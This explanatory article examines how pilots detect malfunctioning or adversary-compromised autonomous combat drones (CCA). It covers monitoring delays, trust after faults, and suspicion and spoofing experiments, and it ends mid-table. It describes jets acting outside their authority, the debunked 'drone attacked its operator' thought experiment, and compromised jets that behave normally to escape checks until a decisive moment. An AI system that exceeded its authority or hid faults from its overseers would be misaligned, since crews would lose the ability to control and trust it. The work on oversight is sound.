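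Live flight exposes pilots to things that simulators reproduce poorly, such as sustained acceleration, a real link that drops out, and another aircraft close enough to hit. But Jbeily also expects CCA to work dozens or even hundreds of miles away, where the pilot may never see them, so much of the training would have to be simulated anyway. His comparison with human wingmen also has limits. People share a general understanding of flying, so a wingman who handles rain sensibly will probably handle fog sensibly too, whereas software may handle one well and fail in the other.

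Flying together is also a slow way to learn about rare failures. Javorsek cited an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The estimate uses the rule that if n hours or miles pass without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate gives 275 million miles without a fatal accident.

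By the same rule, showing that an uncrewed jet has fewer than one serious fault per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without one. A pilot who flew with CCA for 100 hours a year would need 30 years, and the software would change many times in that period. After one year without a serious fault, the pilot's experience would still be compatible with a fault every 33 hours.

Experience can build up much faster across a fleet. Javorsek argued for using whole squadrons of crewed aircraft to test autonomy, because the Air Force had only one or two suitable test aircraft. If 150 CCA each flew 20 hours a month, together they would log 3,000. Pilots would then have to base much of their trust on other people's flights, and squadrons would have to record the AI's mistakes as carefully as its successes.

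## How do crews notice an AI teammate that is malfunctioning?

A squadron can record an AI's mistakes only if somebody notices them. Pilots usually see the AI's behaviour, such as a jet turning away from its task, rather than the fault itself. Even without enemy interference, the same turn can have several quite different causes.

### One turn, four explanations

Suppose the pilot in the invented mission behind the cloud bank tells the uncrewed jet to patrol an area and keep any aircraft it finds in view. A few minutes later, the jet leaves the area and heads north.

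The jet may have a fault. If its navigation software has the wrong position, it may be flying the wrong way to reach its patrol area. Or it may be correctly carrying out a badly specified order, following an aircraft north because the pilot never entered a boundary. If the pilot did enter a boundary and the jet has crossed it, the jet is acting outside its authority. The turn may also be a sensible tactic that the pilot did not expect. A jet allowed to leave the area briefly might fly north to get a second bearing and estimate the range better.

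| Cause of the turn | What the pilot might find on checking | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in navigation | The jet's reported position disagrees with another aircraft's measurement of it | Repair; a new order may not help |
| Badly specified order | All systems healthy; the plan fits the order as entered | A better order |
| Action outside authority | The plan breaks a limit, if the display shows the limits | Cancel the task and withdraw permissions |
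| Sensible but unexpected tactic | All systems healthy; the plan fits the order and the limits | None |

All four look the same on the map. The badly specified order may be the hardest to recognise, because the pilot remembers what they meant but may forget what they entered. A display that showed the entered order next to the jet's current plan would help.

The causes can also overlap, since a fault in the software that stores the boundary would make the jet act outside its authority. Authority depends on what the crew has permitted, so a jet can exceed it while achieving something useful. When a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, the U.S. Air Force stressed that humans kept oversight of the release. A release without human approval would have been outside the jet's authority even if the missile had hit the right target.

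Unexpected tactics are probably much more common than faults, which makes faults harder to notice. Suppose a pilot sees 100 unexpected manoeuvres over several months, and only 2 come from faults. Investigating each one for 10 seconds would take about 17 minutes in total. A pilot who assumed they were all tactics would be right 98 times but miss both faults.

### The simulated drone that killed its operator

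The best-known story about a military drone with a badly specified goal is untrue. In May 2023 Col. Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that had to destroy air-defence missile sites but needed a human's final approval. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, so the drone attacked the operator who refused permission.

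The Air Force ran no such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes a correction the society published on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* reported that he also said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated.

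Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. But a thought experiment is not evidence of how often software behaves this way or how a crew would notice. In a more ordinary version of the problem, a jet ordered to keep an aircraft in view follows it into missile range. The supervising pilot would see a jet working normally and doing exactly what it was ordered to do.

### Why monitoring fails

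Pilots get little practice at noticing rare faults. A pilot who has never seen a particular sensor fail may not recognise the first signs, and months without a fault also encourage complacency.

Slow faults are hard to see even for a pilot who checks carefully. Suppose a jet's true position drifts from its planned route by 1 metre every second. On a tablet map where 5 millimetres represents a kilometre, 20 seconds of drift shows up as a tenth of a millimetre. After ten minutes the error is 600 metres, or 3 millimetres on the map, but the pilot has never seen the symbol jump.

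If the display takes the jet's position from the jet's own faulty navigation system, it will show the jet on course even as the jet drifts away from its route. The crew of the Royal Majesty had the same problem when their ship drifted. Comparing the jet's reported position with an independent measurement would reveal the error. The fighter's radar could supply that measurement, but using it might give away the fighter's position.

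A pilot also needs some idea of what the jet should be doing. Broad instructions, like those the F-22 pilot gave in October 2026, make this harder. A pilot who ordered a heading of 270 degrees knows that 300 is wrong, but one who ordered a patrol may consider either heading reasonable.

The jet could send the pilot its plan in advance, for example to fly north for two minutes and then return. If it is still flying north after four minutes, the pilot has a clear reason to investigate. But the pilot has to read and remember the plan, which takes some of the attention saved by giving a broad order.

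### How long a fault goes unnoticed

The delay before a pilot notices a fault depends on how often the pilot checks the jet and how good each check is. Suppose the pilot checks every T seconds, and each check reveals the fault with probability d. The fault can begin at any moment between two checks, so the next check comes T/2 seconds later on average. Finding the fault takes an average of 1/d checks, and each check after the first adds T seconds:

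mean delay = T/2 + (1/d − 1)T = T(1/d − 1/2)

| Time between checks | Every check reveals the fault (d = 1) | Half of checks reveal it (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| 60 s | 30 s | 90 s |

A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in 10 seconds and 22.5 kilometres in 90.

A busy pilot probably leaves more time between checks, which raises T, and looks more briefly, which lowers d. In the table, either change alone triples the delay, and together they multiply it by nine. Adding aircraft also raises T. A pilot who can spare one glance every 15 seconds could check a single jet four times a minute, but could check each of four jets only once a minute.

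Some delays are also much longer than the mean. With T at 60 seconds and d at 0.5, one fault in 16 stays unnoticed for more than four minutes. Irregular checks increase the mean delay itself. If the gaps between checks alternate between 10 and 110 seconds, they still average 60 seconds, but most faults begin during the long gaps. The mean delay is then 51 seconds instead of 30, even if every check catches the fault. A pilot in a fight will probably check unevenly, several times in a quiet moment and then not at all during an attack.

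The formula assumes that every check has the same chance of revealing the fault. If half of all faults show clearly on the display and the other half don't show at all, a check reveals half of them on average, but the pilot will never find the rest by checking again. For a slow drift, d starts near zero and rises as the error grows, so early checks are very unlikely to reveal it.

Automatic monitoring could reduce T to a second or less. But it would detect only the conditions engineers had programmed it to detect, and its false alarms would distract the pilot from their own checks.

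### Does one bad aircraft spoil trust in the others?

Once a pilot has noticed that one jet is unreliable, they have to decide whether to trust the rest. In 2010 David Keller and Stephen Rice found that a single unreliable aid lowered people's trust in similar aids that worked well. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. In combat, a pilot might stop using three good jets after a fault in the fourth.

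Shaw also looked for the effect in 161 students, who each supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets by themselves. Recognition software labelled each target as friendly or enemy, and students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, all four drones' labels were always right, while for the others, one drone's labels were right only 70 per cent of the time. Some students learned the drones' accuracy in advance and received feedback after each answer, while others got neither.

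Uninformed students with a faulty drone trusted and checked all four drones about equally. The informed students matched their trust more closely to each drone's accuracy, but did not perform clearly better. Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of how well each drone performs may not eliminate the pull-down effect.

The uninformed students may not have known which drone was failing. One drone was 70 per cent accurate and the other three were 100 per cent accurate, for an average of 92.5 per cent. A student who knew only that average would trust the faulty drone far too much and the good ones slightly too little. Also, the students who got feedback were the ones who got the accuracy figures, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

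Joseph Lyons, a scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues tested the pull-down effect on fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024). Thirteen experienced pilots, active and retired, who had flown fighters including the F-16 and F-35, completed six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator (Dolan, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 2024). In each scenario, a pilot monitored four CCA for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable aircraft, and in the other two all the aircraft worked perfectly.

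The unreliable aircraft raised the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other aircraft. Pilots also reported lower workload when they trusted the aircraft more, though this correlation does not show which caused the other. The researchers had given some aircraft different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, in case this helped pilots judge each one separately. Doing so made no detectable difference. Lyons thought the scenarios may not have given pilots enough reason to use those differences.

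Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a drop in trust. An ordinary test comparing each pilot's trust in two conditions would miss a moderate drop about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose pilots rate trust from 1 to 7 and the change in their ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point. Even if the average change among 13 pilots were zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a drop of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.6. Lyons called the sample "pretty small" and wanted other researchers to repeat the study.

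Pilots may avoid a mistake that students make, but the two experiments don't establish this because they differed in more than their participants. The pilots' task was to look for unusual behaviour, which may have made it easier to tell which aircraft was at fault. To test whether expertise matters, researchers would have to give pilots and students the same task.

The experiment with pilots also does not show how well they would notice a rare fault. They knew to look for errors, and two-thirds of the scenarios contained an unreliable aircraft. On real missions, pilots might go months without encountering a fault. A better test would include many uneventful missions before the first fault and record how long each pilot took to report it.

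When all the aircraft run the same software, it is sensible for a pilot to trust the others somewhat less after one makes a mistake. Suppose jet A misidentifies an airliner, and the pilot estimates a one in three chance that the shared software caused the error. Each of the other three jets then has at least a one in three chance of having the same fault. A pilot who still trusted them fully because they had made no mistakes yet would be relying on them too much.

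Evidence from the other jets can restore that trust. If the shared fault would cause an error half the time in similar conditions, and the other three jets each identify an airliner correctly, the chance that they have the fault falls to

(1/3 × 1/8) / (1/3 × 1/8 + 2/3) = 0.06

This assumes that healthy jets are always right, and that conditions were similar each time.

The names and shapes of the aircraft may be a poor guide to which ones share a fault. A YFQ-42 and a YFQ-44 that run the same mission software might share a problem that another YFQ-42, running different software, does not have. Pilots would need to know which software and version each aircraft carries.

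In late 2026, two aircraft of each type flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, which an Air Force officer had called the first real test of CCA within a large force. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reported that the aircraft would practise working with crewed fighters. Such an exercise could provide better evidence on the pull-down effect if the Air Force recorded what crews noticed about each aircraft and how they used the others afterwards.

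### The crash of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport, and nobody was hurt. AIAA's *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Prototype Crashes During California Test Flight* (2026) relayed a report calling it the CCA programme's first known flight mishap. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot with the wrong values may move the controls too much or too little for the manoeuvre.

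*AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributed the crash to a malfunction of the AI system. The published cause is narrower and does not implicate the mission software, or "AI pilot". *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying, while the separate mission software turns a human's directions into manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software.

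This division means that a crew watching the jet on a tablet could miss a fault in the autopilot. The mission software could choose a sensible turn and report it accurately while the autopilot flew it badly. A display that explained why the jet was turning would show nothing wrong. To notice the fault, the pilot would have to compare the intended manoeuvre with how the aircraft was moving.

The autopilot was also new. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, quotes David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft division, as saying that it had flown only about 43 times. The company's standard autopilot, designed for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard, had flown close to 700,000 sorties. That record was little help in judging the new autopilot, which had to manage snap turns while keeping the aircraft within its structural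 limits. Even 43 flights without a failure would have been compatible with a failure rate of one flight in 14, by the 3/n rule behind the self-driving car estimate that Javorsek cited.

The Air Force's response illustrated trust with high specificity well. The service paused YFQ-42A flights, but airmen flew the YFQ-44A in an exercise during the pause. Distrusting every CCA because of one manufacturer's autopilot would have been an example of the pull-down effect.

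General Atomics has not published a timeline of the accident, so it is unclear whether anyone noticed the fault before the crash or had time to respond. A fighter pilot directing the jet might have had only a few seconds to respond.

### The S-70 over Ukraine

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter apparently shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy drone that Russia designed to fly with its Su-57 fighters. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* described two vapour trails near Kostyantynivka, about 20 kilometres from the front line. An object accelerated from the lower trail towards the upper one, and an orange flash followed. Ukrainians later found the wreckage.

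The British Ministry of Defence judged it likely that Russia had lost control of the drone and decided to destroy it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s stealth drone program suffers major setback due to costly friendly fire*. Kyiv Post gave a more detailed account based on radio intercepts, in which the drone malfunctioned, the pilot of an accompanying Su-57 could not regain radio control, and the pilot was ordered to fire as the drone approached Ukrainian-controlled airspace.

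Several parts of this account remain unconfirmed. Militär Aktuell said it was unclear what type of aircraft had fired. DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) reported two competing explanations on the day, a missile from a Ukrainian Su-27 and a faulty data link. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) said it was a matter of speculation how Russia lost control.

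The published accounts also don't establish whether software or a remote operator was flying the S-70, or who first noticed the problem. If only the link failed, the drone may have been carrying out its last order correctly. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how pilots detect a malfunction, but it shows how quickly they may have to respond to one. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds, so a pilot who took an average of 90 seconds to notice a problem would often notice it after the jet had gone that far.

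### Query, restrict, take over, send home or leave behind

A pilot who suspects a fault usually doesn't have time to diagnose it. The easiest response is to query the uncrewed jet, but the answer comes from software that may be faulty. It helps to ask for something the pilot can check independently, such as the jet's bearing and distance from the fighter, which another aircraft can also measure. A query that needs 10 seconds of full attention takes 25 seconds if the pilot can spare only 40 per cent of it, and the jet flies more than 6 kilometres in that time. The exchange may also give the enemy a radio signal to detect.

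Restricting the jet means withdrawing some of its permissions, such as using its radar or leaving a set area. The pilot can still use the jet's sensors and perhaps its missiles, but the jet becomes less useful and may need more orders. A restriction works only if the jet receives and follows it, and a restriction would not have repaired the YFQ-42A's autopilot. Tom's Hardware noted that the Air Force still has to test tactical autonomy, flight control and weapons authorisation as separate functions. If they remain separate in service, a pilot could withdraw a suspect jet's permission to use weapons and still use it to search.

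Taking over the uncrewed jet gives the most control, if the link works and someone has time to fly it. A single-seat pilot almost certainly doesn't, so the practical option is to hand the jet to an operator on the ground, who then has to learn what it was doing. White (2026) reports in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that a Reaper's remote crew flew it without power for nearly 10 minutes before a forced landing, but that crew didn't also have a fighter to fly.

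Sending the jet home removes it from the fight. A pilot with an F-22 and two fully armed Furies would go from fourteen missiles to ten. If the fault is in the navigation or the flight controls, the journey home may also endanger other aircraft and people on the ground.

Whether to send the jet home depends on how likely a fault is. Suppose losing a healthy jet for the rest of the mission costs 10, and keeping a faulty one costs 50. With a fault probability of p, sending it home is worthwhile when

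50p > 10(1 − p)

so p has to be above about 17 per cent. After one odd turn, with the 2 per cent chance of a fault from the earlier example, the pilot should keep the jet. But suppose the pilot queries it and gets an answer that faulty jets give 15 times as often as healthy ones. The chance of a fault rises to 23 per cent, and sending the jet home becomes the better choice. A pilot who is too busy to make the query has to choose with much poorer information, and a restriction may then be a reasonable compromise.

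Leaving the jet behind takes the least attention at that moment, but it may mean losing the aircraft and its weapons. The jet could also continue with its last order. According to Tom's Hardware, the Air Force still has to decide what a CCA does when it can't receive instructions.

Wreckage can also be valuable to an enemy. US forces destroyed the Reaper after its forced landing. Russia reportedly fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the remains of the S-70, but Ukraine still recovered key components, according to RBC-Ukraine. A pilot who abandons a jet over enemy territory may therefore need to request a second strike to destroy it, or fire one of the fighter's own missiles at it before leaving.

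## How do crews recognise an AI teammate that has been compromised?

A compromised jet can fly as well as a healthy one even though it no longer serves the crew's purpose. An adversary who has altered its inputs, software or communications may leave it working normally for weeks and interfere only at a chosen moment. An accidental fault is no more likely in the worst minute of a fight than in any other, but an adversary may wait for that minute, when the pilot is checking least.

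### Why a good record stops being evidence

Suppose a jet has just delivered 20 correct tracks, and the pilot wonders whether its sensor is faulty. In the software-update example, a healthy jet is accurate 95 per cent of the time and a damaged one 60 per cent. At those rates, a healthy jet is nearly 10,000 times more likely than a damaged one to produce this record, so the pilot can almost rule out a fault.

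If an adversary has compromised the jet but it behaves normally until the attack, it is just as likely as a healthy jet to deliver 20 correct tracks, so the pilot cannot use that record to detect the compromise. Thousands of fault-free hours across a fleet have the same weakness, because the 3/n rule is valid only if failures happen at random.

What the crew can see are the effects of the interference, and each has an innocent explanation that is usually far more likely.

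| What the crew sees | Innocent explanation | A check outside the jet's own reports |
|---|---|---|
| False position: the jet is not where its symbol is | Navigation drift | Another aircraft measures the jet's position |
| False track: nothing is where the track says | Sensor error | A different type of sensor looks at the same place |
| Altered order: the jet does something the pilot did not ask for | A badly specified order | The pilot compares the order as sent with the order as received |
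| Missing report: the jet says nothing about an aircraft it should have seen | Terrain, weather or a poor link | Another jet searches the same area |

A missing report is probably the hardest to notice, because nothing on the display changes. The pilot has to realise that the jet should have reported something by now.

### Suspicion is not low trust

In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) reviewed research from fields including psychology, communication and marketing, and proposed a definition of suspicion for people working with information technology. They concluded that suspicion has three components that have to occur together. The person is uncertain, thinks that someone may intend harm, and spends mental effort on the problem, for example by generating alternative explanations for something that doesn't fit.

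Low trust does not require uncertainty, suspicion of malice or much mental effort. A pilot whose uncrewed jet has mistaken airliners for bombers all month may expect the next track to be wrong and ignore it, without suspecting that anyone caused the errors. A suspicious pilot may have trusted the jet completely until a minute ago, but is now unsure whether the track is a mistake, a real aircraft or something an enemy wants the pilot to see.

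Bobko and colleagues argue that trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. If they are right, a pilot with well-founded trust in a jet may be slow to consider that someone has compromised it. The pilot in the last example may also miss an attack, because they already expect bad tracks from an unreliable jet.

Suspicion helps a crew if it changes what they do. *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks* (2015) describes it as the link between a computer operator's normal work and the change in behaviour needed to detect and react to an attack. A pilot, for example, might stop using a track and look for evidence from another source.

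### Too busy to be suspicious

If suspicion takes mental effort, a busy crew should be less suspicious. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this idea for the US Air Force with 261 psychology students. Each time the students chose a route for a simulated military convoy, software recommended one of three options. During training, all the students read that enemy agents might have infiltrated the software.

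The experimenters gave some students only 15 seconds per decision and made others calculate fuel figures by hand. Of the rest, some faced both demands and some faced neither. The experimenters also varied whether the software recommended the best route every time, the worst route every time, or a mixture. Each student filled in a 20-item suspicion questionnaire once, with statements such as "I was suspicious of the Automated Route Management System during the session".

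Suspicion generally fell as workload rose, but workload explained only about 3 per cent of the variation between students. The effect was clearest for the mental effort component of suspicion. Workload had no significant effect on uncertainty or on the belief that someone might intend harm, although according to the report's discussion it reduced that belief too. Busy students may have been as ready to believe that someone intended harm but spent less time thinking about what that person might be doing.

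Students were most suspicious when the advice was always bad and generally least suspicious when it was always good. The researchers had expected mixed advice to cause the most suspicion, because it is the hardest to predict. A compromised jet that delivers good tracks until a decisive moment could be hard to catch, because it would resemble the software that students suspected least. However, the experiment measured feelings of suspicion, and the students had no attack to find. It also can't show whether busy people would think of an attack without being warned beforehand.

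Calhoun and colleagues also summarise preliminary findings from an experiment with 370 people in which suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. In another experiment, people became more suspicious after a group discussion, especially when the researchers had arranged for one member of the group to express suspicion. One pilot's doubts could therefore spread through a formation by radio, whether or not they were justified, and fade before anyone had resolved them.

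### A mistake or a betrayal

People seem to react more strongly when a machine appears to have betrayed their trust than when it appears to have made a mistake. In a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming*, Clark (2018) compared competence violations, which are failures of ability such as misidentifying a target, with integrity violations, which are breaches of the principles that people expect a partner to follow, such as honesty.

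Participants did a series of visual search and investment tasks on a computer with an automated teammate. In each session, the teammate committed one kind of violation, either of integrity or of competence. Average reported trust was significantly lower with integrity violations. Participants' reported trust also matched the amount they invested in the teammate more closely than it matched their reliance on it, so some apparently kept relying on a teammate they no longer trusted much. The kind of violation made a larger difference to behaviour among participants who invested more.

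This reaction would protect a crew only if they recognised the violation for what it was. A false track that looks like an ordinary sensor error would presumably reduce their trust in the jet no more than a real error does. Clark's participants also weren't flying an aircraft or fighting an enemy, and the experiment measured how they reacted to a violation rather than whether they could detect one.

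### A ground vehicle and its sentinel

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment on detection, in which 32 US Air Force officers went through eight simulated missions with an uncrewed ground vehicle. A "sentinel", an automated aid that detects cyberattacks, could alert them. In some missions the sentinel missed an attack, and in others it raised a false alarm. The researchers rated how desirable each officer's response was and measured how long it took.

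When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers still became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions varied widely, and Gay and colleagues classed 17.2 per cent of them as less desirable and 21.9 per cent as over-reliance. When the sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3 per cent of responses were highly desirable.

These percentages fit 64 responses to each kind of error, which would be two missions for each of the 32 officers. On that basis, 11 responses to missed attacks were less desirable and 14 were over-reliant, while only 3 responses to false alarms fell short of highly desirable. If no response was counted as both less desirable and over-reliant, about 39 per cent of responses to missed attacks were poor.

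An alert made officers more suspicious only when an attack accompanied it. They seem to have checked the vehicle after an alert and relaxed if they found nothing wrong. Gay likewise concluded in a doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, that alerts prompt a wider search for information, which may then lead to suspicion.

Gay and colleagues measured team performance by the quality and speed of responses, and found that it was worse when suspicion was higher. This does not show that suspicion is harmful, because a confusing mission could both make officers more suspicious and slow them down, and the officers had most reason for suspicion in the missions with attacks. The result for speed is also uncertain. Gay's dissertation mentions a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that more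 suspicious officers responded faster. The two accounts may use opposite scales for time.

The finding most likely to apply in a cockpit is that people can take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, since a fighter pilot has even less time than these officers to look for trouble without being prompted. The officers' good responses to false alarms are less likely to carry over. They could concentrate on one vehicle, and a ground vehicle can stop while its operator thinks, whereas a pilot has to keep flying the fighter while investigating another jet. Attacks were also common in the experiment, which gave officers good reason to take every alert seriously, but a squadron might not do so after months of false alarms.

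### Comparing a camera with a map

A drone's operator can use its camera to check the position shown on a map. In one experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 34 supervised simulated drones that might report a false position. Half had little experience of video games, and none received special training in detecting attacks. Each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Their main task was to count road intersections in the camera images, and they also had to keep the drones out of danger areas.

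During an attack, a drone turned away from its route by at least 30 degrees while the map showed a false position. A notification appeared 10 to 20 seconds later, but about half of all notifications were false alarms. Participants could then check whether the roads, coastline and buildings in the camera picture matched those on the map. If they did not match, participants were supposed to take over the drone and send it home.

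| Notification | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 78% | 22% |
| False alarm | 84% | 16% |

In 65 per cent of sessions, participants judged more than 80 per cent of notifications correctly. But they lost at least one drone in 12 of the 72 sessions. Unusual road patterns were the most useful landmarks, with 86 per cent of judgements correct, compared with about 80 per cent for coastlines and distinctive buildings.

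How well participants counted intersections was unrelated to how accurately they judged the notifications or how long they spent judging them, so these checks seem to have done little harm to the main task. However, participants who spent longer counting judged fewer notifications correctly (a correlation of −0.28), so the main task may have interfered with the checks. Participants who took longer over the checks were also less accurate (−0.38), perhaps because the difficult cases took longest.

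Doubling the number of drones did not significantly change how well participants judged attacks, but average damage to the drones rose from 9.6 to 31.4 points. Participants may have kept up their checks for attacks by giving less attention to steering around danger. A fighter pilot who did the same might correctly identify a false position but miss a missile.

The experiment is a poor guide to how often people would notice a false position unprompted, because notifications told participants which drone to examine, and roughly half the time something really was wrong. Participants also had camera pictures that the experimenters guaranteed were genuine. A jet's camera would show no roads to compare over open sea or thick cloud.

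### What pilots do with false information

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how pilots recognise a compromised AI teammate. In the closest recent work with pilots, they received false navigation data in their own aircraft. For *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had 30 student pilots, from beginners to flight instructors, fly a simulated Cessna 172. In one flight, false distances and headings led towards the wrong airport. In another, false data led towards the wrong runway in poor visibility. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

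All the students appeared to assume at first that an instrument or radio had failed, and they took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. An uncrewed jet flying at 250 metres per second would cover nearly 12 kilometres in that time. The students spent about 70 per cent of their viewing time on the displays that included the false data, although other instruments were still correct. In the flight towards the wrong airport, the moving map showed the aircraft's real path because the simulator couldn't falsify it.

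Response times averaged 52 seconds among beginners and 42 seconds among the most advanced students. Durieux and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but they compare it with a critical value of 7.71, which would fit two groups with six measurements in all, not three groups totalling 30 people. Experience may well help, but this test is weak evidence that it does. The researchers also left out the alarms and air traffic controllers that would normally help a pilot.

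An older experiment separated the effect of an attack from that of a warning. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, analysed the decisions of 21 licensed pilots who flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand. For ten of them, a navigation needle swung as if they had just passed a radio beacon that was still several miles ahead. A pilot who relied on the needle would turn too early. Every pilot flew once with the air traffic controller's warning that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and once without it.

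| Situation | Average workload (NASA-TLX, of 100) | Pilots who turned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 11 of 11 |
| False warning | 37 | 8 of 11 |
| Attack with a warning | 42 | 7 of 10 |
| Attack without a warning | 49 | 4 of 10 |

The pilots under attack averaged more than 6,000 flight hours, compared with about 950 for the others, so inexperience probably does not explain their mistakes. The attack also drew their attention away from flying. Without a warning, they spent 35 per cent of their viewing time on the basic flight instruments, whereas pilots who were not under attack spent 60 per cent.

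With a warning, three more of the pilots under attack turned correctly, but three of the pilots who were not under attack turned wrongly. Neither change was statistically significant in this small sample. The false warning seems to have harmed these pilots' decisions more than false alarms harmed those of the officers in Gay and colleagues' study, perhaps because the pilots were hand-flying an approach and the warning did not name a system to check.

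Gontar and colleagues concluded that the pilots had not considered an attack when they tried to solve the problem. They explain this with a model of how people detect deception, in which a person notices that something doesn't fit, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and then decides. Someone who doesn't think of an attack as a possible explanation will not detect it, however carefully they test the others. A crew would then treat a compromised jet as a faulty one.

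An experiment led by the University of Oxford found similar difficulty among 30 airline pilots who fly the Airbus A320. According to AIN's *Pilots Ill-equipped for Cockpit Cyberattacks, Says Oxford Team* (2020), the researchers found that pilots' extensive training in handling faults often did not fully prepare them to recognise and manage attacks.

Recent experiments with deceptive AI have studied people other than aircrew, doing other tasks. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) gave 17 people deceptive AI guidance in a virtual-reality drone task. The researchers hope that an early brain response to what people see could reveal when an operator is overcoming such guidance. They calculated team results afterwards by combining individual data, so nobody has shown that the signal would help a crew during a mission.

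### How much a warning should change the pilot's mind

Suppose an adversary has compromised the AI teammate on 1 sortie in 1,000. Suppose also that a warning system detects 95 per cent of these cases and gives a false warning on 2 per cent of sorties with an uncompromised teammate. The table shows the expected results over 100,000 sorties.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 95 | 5 | 100 |
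| Healthy | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

When a pilot receives a warning, the chance that the jet is compromised is

95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 per cent

Even with this apparently excellent system, there are about 21 false warnings for every real one. A second, independent sign can change this considerably. If the sign is 20 times likelier in a compromised jet than in a healthy one, the odds rise from 95 / 1,998 to

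20 × 95 / 1,998 = 0.95

and the chance of compromise is 0.95 / 1.95, or about 49 per cent.

Human checks may provide much weaker evidence. People in the camera experiment decided that a drone was under attack in 78 per cent of real cases and 16 per cent of false alarms, so they were only about five times as likely to report an attack when it was real. If a pilot checked as well as they did, a verdict of "compromised" after the warning would raise the chance of a compromise from 4.5 to 19 per cent, and a verdict of "healthy" would reduce it to about 1.2 per cent.

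A 4.5 per cent chance that a jet is compromised may be enough to act on, depending on the harm the jet could do. In the earlier example, keeping a faulty jet did five times as much harm as sending a healthy one home, so the pilot needed at least a 17 per cent chance that the jet was faulty before sending it home. If a compromised jet could lead the crew into attacking friendly aircraft, keeping it might do 50 times as much harm, and the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. A single warning would then justify sending the jet home, even though it would probably be healthy. An adversary who could cause false warnings could therefore also remove healthy jets from the fight.

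If there is no warning, the chance of compromise in the example falls to about 1 in 20,000. That is reassuring only if the adversary can't also silence the warning system.

### Signs that arrive by the same data link

The 49 per cent calculation multiplied the odds by 20 because the second sign was independent of the warning. Two signs are not independent if one cause can produce both, and signs that arrive over the same data link often share a cause.

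Suppose the second sign is a gap in the jet's reports. Gaps occur in 80 per cent of compromised sorties and 4 per cent of healthy ones, which is the ratio of 20. But poor reception causes many of the false warnings, and it also causes gaps. Among healthy jets that have already given a false warning, gaps might occur in 40 per cent of sorties. After a warning, a gap is then only twice as likely in a compromised jet as in a healthy one:

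2 × 95 / 1,998 = 0.095

The chance of compromise is therefore about 9 per cent. A pilot who treated the two signs as independent would think it was 49 per cent.

A pilot can become too confident that an uncrewed jet is healthy by treating its reports as independent evidence. Its reported position, fuel state, track and message that all systems are working may agree because the same altered software produced all four. A fifth report from the jet would then add little. Even a camera picture is independent evidence only if the adversary couldn't have altered it on its way to the cockpit.

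A radar measurement of the jet's position from another aircraft is better evidence, because interference with the jet's reports would not change where the radar detects it. The pilot's eyes also do not depend on the link, but they are no help with a jet 50 kilometres away.

### Ways to help, and what they cost

Each of the main defences adds some work or some false alarms.

| Defence | Extra work for the pilot | False alarms or loss of use |
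|---|---|---|
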